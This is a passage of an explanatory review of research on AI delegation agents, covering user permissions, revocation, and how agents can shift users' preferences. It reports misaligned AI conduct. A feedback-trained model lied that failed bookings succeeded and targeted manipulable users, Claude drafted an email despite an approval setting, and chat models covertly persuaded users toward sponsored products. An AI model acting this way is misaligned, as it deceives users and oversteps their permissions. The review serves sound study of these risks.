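| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on permissions | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After adjustment for the type and order of actions, the policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with per-action approval was too small to be reliable.

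The rules failed mainly because most of them left each decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

People with policies also approved each of the seven actions more often than people in the other groups. Selection explains part of this, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the question. It can't explain the whole result, since 60% of all overreach was allowed in the policy group, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Participants may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad actions, but Yan didn't test why they approved more. People with policies felt as much in control as everyone else.

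Firmer rules would have helped in one category, reading private information. Both actions in it were overreach, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it. If all 35 had done so, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54% without affecting any task. The other categories included both wanted and unwanted actions, and participants' "never" rules there blocked 11 necessary actions.

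Some of these approvals were less serious than the word "overreach" suggests. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants in every group approved and many may have welcomed. The study also involved no real money or messages. Yan recruited some of the policy participants later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

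The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes users can set limits in advance. Given a simple choice, most people postponed the decision and then usually said yes. A parent setting a rule for "spending money" would probably choose "ask" too. The permission written out above settles more in advance because it covers only one kind of ticket, but someone has to write it, and Yan did not test rules that narrow.

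Yan suggests that the agent could draft these permissions. After the user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the agent could ask the user to grant a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for messages to anyone else. Fleming and Cohen's email agent did something similar in 1998.

Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises what it covers. In a separate test on ordinary descriptions of software tools, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

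### Research proposals and products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, along with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve proposals reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or by predicting them. Twelve enforce the rules by fixed means, such as ordinary code, and eleven define them formally, but none fully combines all three.

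Withdrawal gets the least attention. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two update their rules from the user's decisions but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. In such a system, the parent couldn't undo changes that their own approvals had made to the agent's authority.

The commercial agents mostly let users revise permissions, but they offered a poor choice between constant questions and automatic review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted users for approval of every action that needed permission and did not let them approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

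Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. Its stated reason was that the request implied permission. The inference was reasonable and the draft harmless, but a user who had chosen that setting would expect to be asked first. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users had no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder.

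Michael and Roesner couldn't see how these products worked internally. They examined the products in May and June 2026, and companies change such settings often.

### When an imperfect agent is worth using

A user doesn't need an agent that shares all their values. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fee. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this reasoning applies to AI, considering the agent's accuracy, its alignment with the user's values, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options it can access.

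In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob can find out one value that isn't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would open it only when the two remaining values had a positive average, and she would average 2.33.

But Bob's values differ from hers. Half the time he gains an extra 4 from opening the box, and half the time he loses 3. As a result, he opens it too readily or not readily enough, and Alice averages 1.92. His information is worth 0.33 to her and his misalignment takes away 0.42, so she should decide for herself, though a slightly better informed Bob would be worth using.

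Whether to delegate can also depend on which options the agent can reach. In another example, Bob has Alice's values and information but can choose from five boxes while she has three. If each available box is equally likely to come up, she averages 0.67 alone and 1.90 through him, so she gains as long as she pays him less than 1.23 each time. A booking agent that searches airlines the parent has never heard of has the same advantage, though wider reach can also bring in worse options.

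The requirements are much stricter for an agent to which a user would delegate any decision whatsoever. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, anyone who learned exactly what such an agent believes and values would have to agree with its preferences. Few agents will meet this condition, so users should normally limit delegation to specific contexts.

A standing permission creates that context. Suppose the agent is right about 98% of the parent's solo trips and 5% of the family trips, and a right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. Over an even mix of trips, the agent averages 0.3 per booking, barely better than making no bookings. If it has permission for solo trips only, the parent can choose the family flights. The agent then averages 9.6 per booking, even though its knowledge of the parent is as poor as before.

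The calculation only works if the parent has a fair idea of how accurate the agent is on each kind of trip. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both sides consistently maximise expected value, which they admit is unrealistic for people and language models.

### Passing authority on and taking it back

A booking agent may hand part of its task to other agents, such as one that makes payments. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes that each agent in such a chain should give the next one only the access that its part of the task requires. The payment agent could then pay one airline a fixed sum, without access to the parent's calendar or the rest of the card's credit. Amazon's Kiro, which inherited an engineer's elevated access, shows what can happen without this rule.

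Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, and in some cases a person would have to approve it first. Agents with a poor record would face compulsory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while those with a good record would work with little intervention.

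The system would also automatically cancel an agent's credentials along the whole chain if the agent's reputation score suddenly fell or a monitoring system detected suspicious behaviour. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking agents continuously and raising or lowering their authority as the evidence changes, because the prospect of losing a job or a professional reputation does not restrain them as it does human employees who have discretion.

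These designs have not been tested in experiments. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that an agent can improve its reputation score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For a personal agent, a good overall reputation can also hide repeated mistakes with one user. A booking agent may serve a million travellers well but have outdated information about one parent, and its reputation would remain excellent while it kept buying that parent the wrong flights. Only a limit tied to the parent's own permission, such as the six-month expiry, would stop it.

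## When the agent changes the habits it learns from

In the examples so far, the parent's goals changed because of a birth, and the agent was slow to detect the change. An agent can also cause such a change. It chooses which flights to show the parent and which one to preselect. When the parent accepts the preselected flight, the agent records that as a preference and includes more flights of the same kind in the next shortlist.

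Suppose the parent would pick the cheapest flight 60% of the time from a neutral list, but 80% of the time when the agent has preselected it. The agent preselects it because the parent picks it most often, and the recorded rate moves towards 80%. More data won't correct the error, since every new booking comes from a list with the same default. At this point the record is wrong, but the parent's habit hasn't changed. If the parent gets used to cheap flights and would now pick the cheapest 80% of the time even from a neutral list, the agent has changed the habit it was trying to learn.

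*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar loop, in which people and an AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. The system combines the people's beliefs and reports the result back, and each person treats the report as new evidence even though it includes their own earlier belief. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the system's belief, where 1 means as much weight as their own. With n people, the group never settles on the truth if n · λ₁ · λ₂ is greater than 1.

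For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The condition is stricter for one user with a personal agent: λ₁ · λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one side must give the other more weight than itself. An agent that learns nearly everything about a user from acceptances may well give them that much weight. The evidence is about groups. In logs of real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found that users' messages became less diverse after new versions were released, though in some cases diversity rose.

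### Habits kept, habits created and values changed

An agent can entrench a user's existing habit. If the agent shortlists only cheap flights, the parent never sees that a direct flight costs $30 more, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that a system that satisfies current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to revise them.

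An agent can also create a habit. A user who has always taken the train to the airport accepts a taxi that the agent adds to one early booking. The agent adds a taxi to the next trip and the one after, and a year later the user no longer looks up the trains.

An agent can go further and change what a user values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up routinely eating fast food without guilt, and is truly satisfied.

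The record shows a run of approvals for all three users. A neutral list would show the parent what the shortlists left out, and the taxi user could compare this year's trips with last year's. Neither check helps with Alice, because she already knows that she used to eat differently and now prefers fast food. Her new desire also meets the earlier test for a goal, because she stands by it.

### How an agent gains from a predictable user

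Suppose an agent suggests one dinner a week and scores a point whenever the user approves. One policy follows the user's varied tastes, and the user approves 70% of its suggestions. Another keeps suggesting the same three dishes. The user approves 50% of these suggestions for the first ten weeks, but then gets used to the dishes and approves 95%.

| Average approvals after | Varied menu | Narrow menu |
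|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 18 weeks | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 52 weeks | 36.4 | 44.9 |

Over a year, the narrow menu gets more approvals, although the agent has become no better at finding out what the user likes. A training process that tries many policies and keeps the ones with the most approvals over a year will keep the narrow menu, even if nobody intends it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the general problem, in which a learning system can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing people so that they are easier to predict. The paper shows that this can still happen when each suggestion is scored only on the user's immediate response, a precaution meant to stop the narrow menu's later gains from making up for its poor start.

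In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from its immediate score should not cooperate, so cooperation shows that later gains are influencing it. Simple learners passed, but they often failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that tended to cooperate were already collecting the benefits when selection happened, so they survived. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a common learning method, failed in three of five runs.

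Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. With population-based training the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests drifted faster and further.

A company makes a similar selection when it tests several versions of its agent for months and keeps the one with the best approval figures. Even if each version learns only from immediate reactions, the comparison can favour the version whose users have become predictable.

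### Which preferences should count

By the user's old tastes the narrow menu is a poor service, and by the new ones it is excellent. Carroll and colleagues built a model to make this choice of standard explicit. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions, which has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Their dynamic version adds a set of "cognitive states" θ, which cover the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state and the next θ follow the probability

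T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action can therefore change the function that will score later actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences but makes him a believer, and each one he sees after that scores +100 by his new preferences. If the agent scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so an agent that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with two sets of preferences and no way back, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average score is higher afterward.

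An agent judged by Bob's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please. But if Bob is a believer when the agent learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will try to win him back if he changes his mind. The same standard can also push people away from their initial preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and he hates it once he does.

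Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a defect in each.

| Standard | How it judges the agent | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Each step by the preferences held at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final | Every step by the preferences held at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial | Every step by the preferences held at the start | Locks people in, or leads to outcomes like Derek's |
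| Natural | By the preferences the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving those preferences, and can still lead to Derek's outcome |
| Current, with no influence allowed | As "current", but preferences must develop as they would without the agent | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |
| Immediate | Only the next step counts | Can still reward influence, and makes the agent less capable |
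| Privileged | By one set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must find the agent at least as good as no agent | Often only inaction qualifies |

Developers often adopt one of these standards without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time use something like the current standard, and that chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers use something like the final one. By the same reasoning, the parent's agent uses the initial standard, because it judges each new flight by preferences it learned before the birth.

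The model assumes that the agent knows every reward function, so the standards would conflict even if an agent knew its user's preferences perfectly. This conflict complicates Yang's rule that the user's present instruction should govern the task. The rule works for the parent, whose goals changed independently of the agent, but the agent may have caused Alice to give her present instruction.

### Experiments with language models

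Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

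Another setting comes close to the creation of a habit. Users asked whether to do something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who did it had a good experience and could give better ratings afterwards. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. In a third setting, which imitated therapy, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the rest, so averages across all users would hardly reveal the problem.

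These models learned within conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers trained models over as many as ten steps, they saw no clear increase in harmful behaviour, possibly because the training was unstable. The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit approval, but they don't reproduce the slow shaping of tastes in the dinner example.

Some users approve of help that may work against them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some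 users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The study doesn't establish that training on approval caused these conversations, and it covers users of a chatbot rather than of a delegation agent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes a lack of real-world benchmarks for personalisation over time. None of the experiments described here follows real people and their agents for months, which is how long a habit may take to change.

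### The objection that all help changes people

A rule against all influence would forbid much of what makes an agent useful. A good tutor changes what a student enjoys reading, and few people would call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence is the main purpose of some systems, such as tutoring programs and therapy chatbots. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a change in behaviour from a loss of power over one's life. For example, someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is still just as able to live by their values.

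Consent is one way to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. Alice asked for help to eat better, so an assistant that gradually gave her a taste for vegetables would have her permission, but she never agreed to have her worries soothed away. Derek, though, could consent to becoming a poet and still hate the result. Consent given afterwards is also weak evidence that the influence was acceptable if the agent's influence produced that consent.

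Qiu and colleagues point out that an agent's influence on a user may be reversible. The taxi user can take the train tomorrow. Bob can also stop reading conspiracy theories, but he no longer wants to, so the freedom to go back only protects people who still want to.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline of how the person's preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing. This allows for changes like the parent's. But the baseline is hard to apply to a delegation agent, because without one the parent would have used a booking site with its own rankings and advertisements. The baseline also isn't always good for the user. Without an assistant, Alice might have eaten just as badly and also worried about it.

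Krueger and colleagues ask whether the change serves the system's purpose. A collision alarm is meant to reduce collisions, so it serves its purpose when it makes people drive more safely. A news recommender can improve its score by making its readers more predictable, but it was meant to predict the interests they already had. By this test, the narrow menu is a fault unless the user asked for a simpler diet. The test is incomplete because someone has to define the purpose, and the company may define it differently from the user.

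### When the provider profits from the choice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. A randomly selected fifth of the catalogue was sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page and others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

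| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

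Position made little difference, while persuasion nearly tripled the share who chose sponsored books. The labels did not significantly reduce that share. The harm to these readers is less clear. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers $1 instead of the book, those who had been persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. The share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points after they learned of the sponsorship.

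An adaptive agent would also store the choice. If the user model recorded "likes thrillers" after a reader accepted a sponsored thriller, the agent would keep recommending thrillers after the campaign ended, and nothing in the record would show that an advertiser had paid for the first recommendation. Salvi and colleagues studied a single choice, so they didn't test this.

A sponsor can also influence what the agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives the example of two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. One is much more comfortable, and the other is much better on a feature that the shopper may value most. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and the shopper truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the comfortable pair. The program that recommends the headphones doesn't know who the sponsor is, so inspecting its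 ranking would reveal nothing wrong.

Li tested a model that wrote questions for shoppers in 40 simulated cases. Telling the model that the platform would profit from one product changed no choices, but telling it to ask about that product's strength and leave out the rival's raised the share of choices favoring the sponsored product from 40% to 70%. Adding a neutral question when the first answer left too much doubt removed nearly all the harm. Because the shoppers were invented and the harmful instruction was explicit, the study shows that this form of influence is possible, but not that companies use it.

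Charging users directly would remove the sponsor. *Delegated agents in practice*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, imagines agents sold by monthly subscription and suggests that companies that depend on third-party revenue will struggle to earn users' trust. But a subscription company also wants satisfied customers, and predictable customers are easier to satisfy. The post lists reasons its argument might be wrong, including the possibility that making users' preferences more alike is easier than catering to their differences.

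### Safeguards and their tests

A designer can penalise the agent for changing its user's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives each item a simulated user chose three scores, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The ordinary recommenders maximised only the first score, while the penalised one maximised the sum of all three.

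| Score by | Long horizon | Short horizon | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

The penalty lowered engagement, the first score, by about 30%, but the users' original selves would have been much happier with the result. The sum was higher partly because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to raise it. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The natural baseline is harder to estimate for a delegation agent, since users wouldn't want it to buy random flights to find out how their tastes would develop.

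A penalty on all change would also discourage an agent from helping Alice eat better. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the agent's incentive to change people rather than reward it for keeping them the same, so that good arguments can still change someone's mind.

Short horizons are one way to do that, and the table suggests they help. In the dinner example, an agent that looked less than 18 weeks ahead would have no reason to narrow the menu. But a short horizon can hide harm that appears later, such as a reader's loss of trust after clicking on clickbait. The models that Williams and colleagues trained also learned to manipulate over one or two exchanges.

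Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but failed in the news simulation. It is also a poor fit for personal agents, because an agent that keeps changing users can't adapt to any one user's habits.

Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

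Periodically offering alternatives would address the loop more directly. Having the parent choose every tenth flight personally, as suggested earlier, would do this, provided the list is neutral. The agent could also ask about goals separately from any purchase and store the answers where approvals can't overwrite them. None of the experiments described here tested either safeguard on real users over time.

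Asking about goals also has a weakness, because if the agent has already changed what Alice values, her answer will reflect that change. Li's result also suggests that a provider with something to sell shouldn't choose the wording. The agent could ask Alice the same question every few months, in words fixed in advance, and show her what she answered before. She might still choose the fast food, but she would see that she once asked for the opposite.
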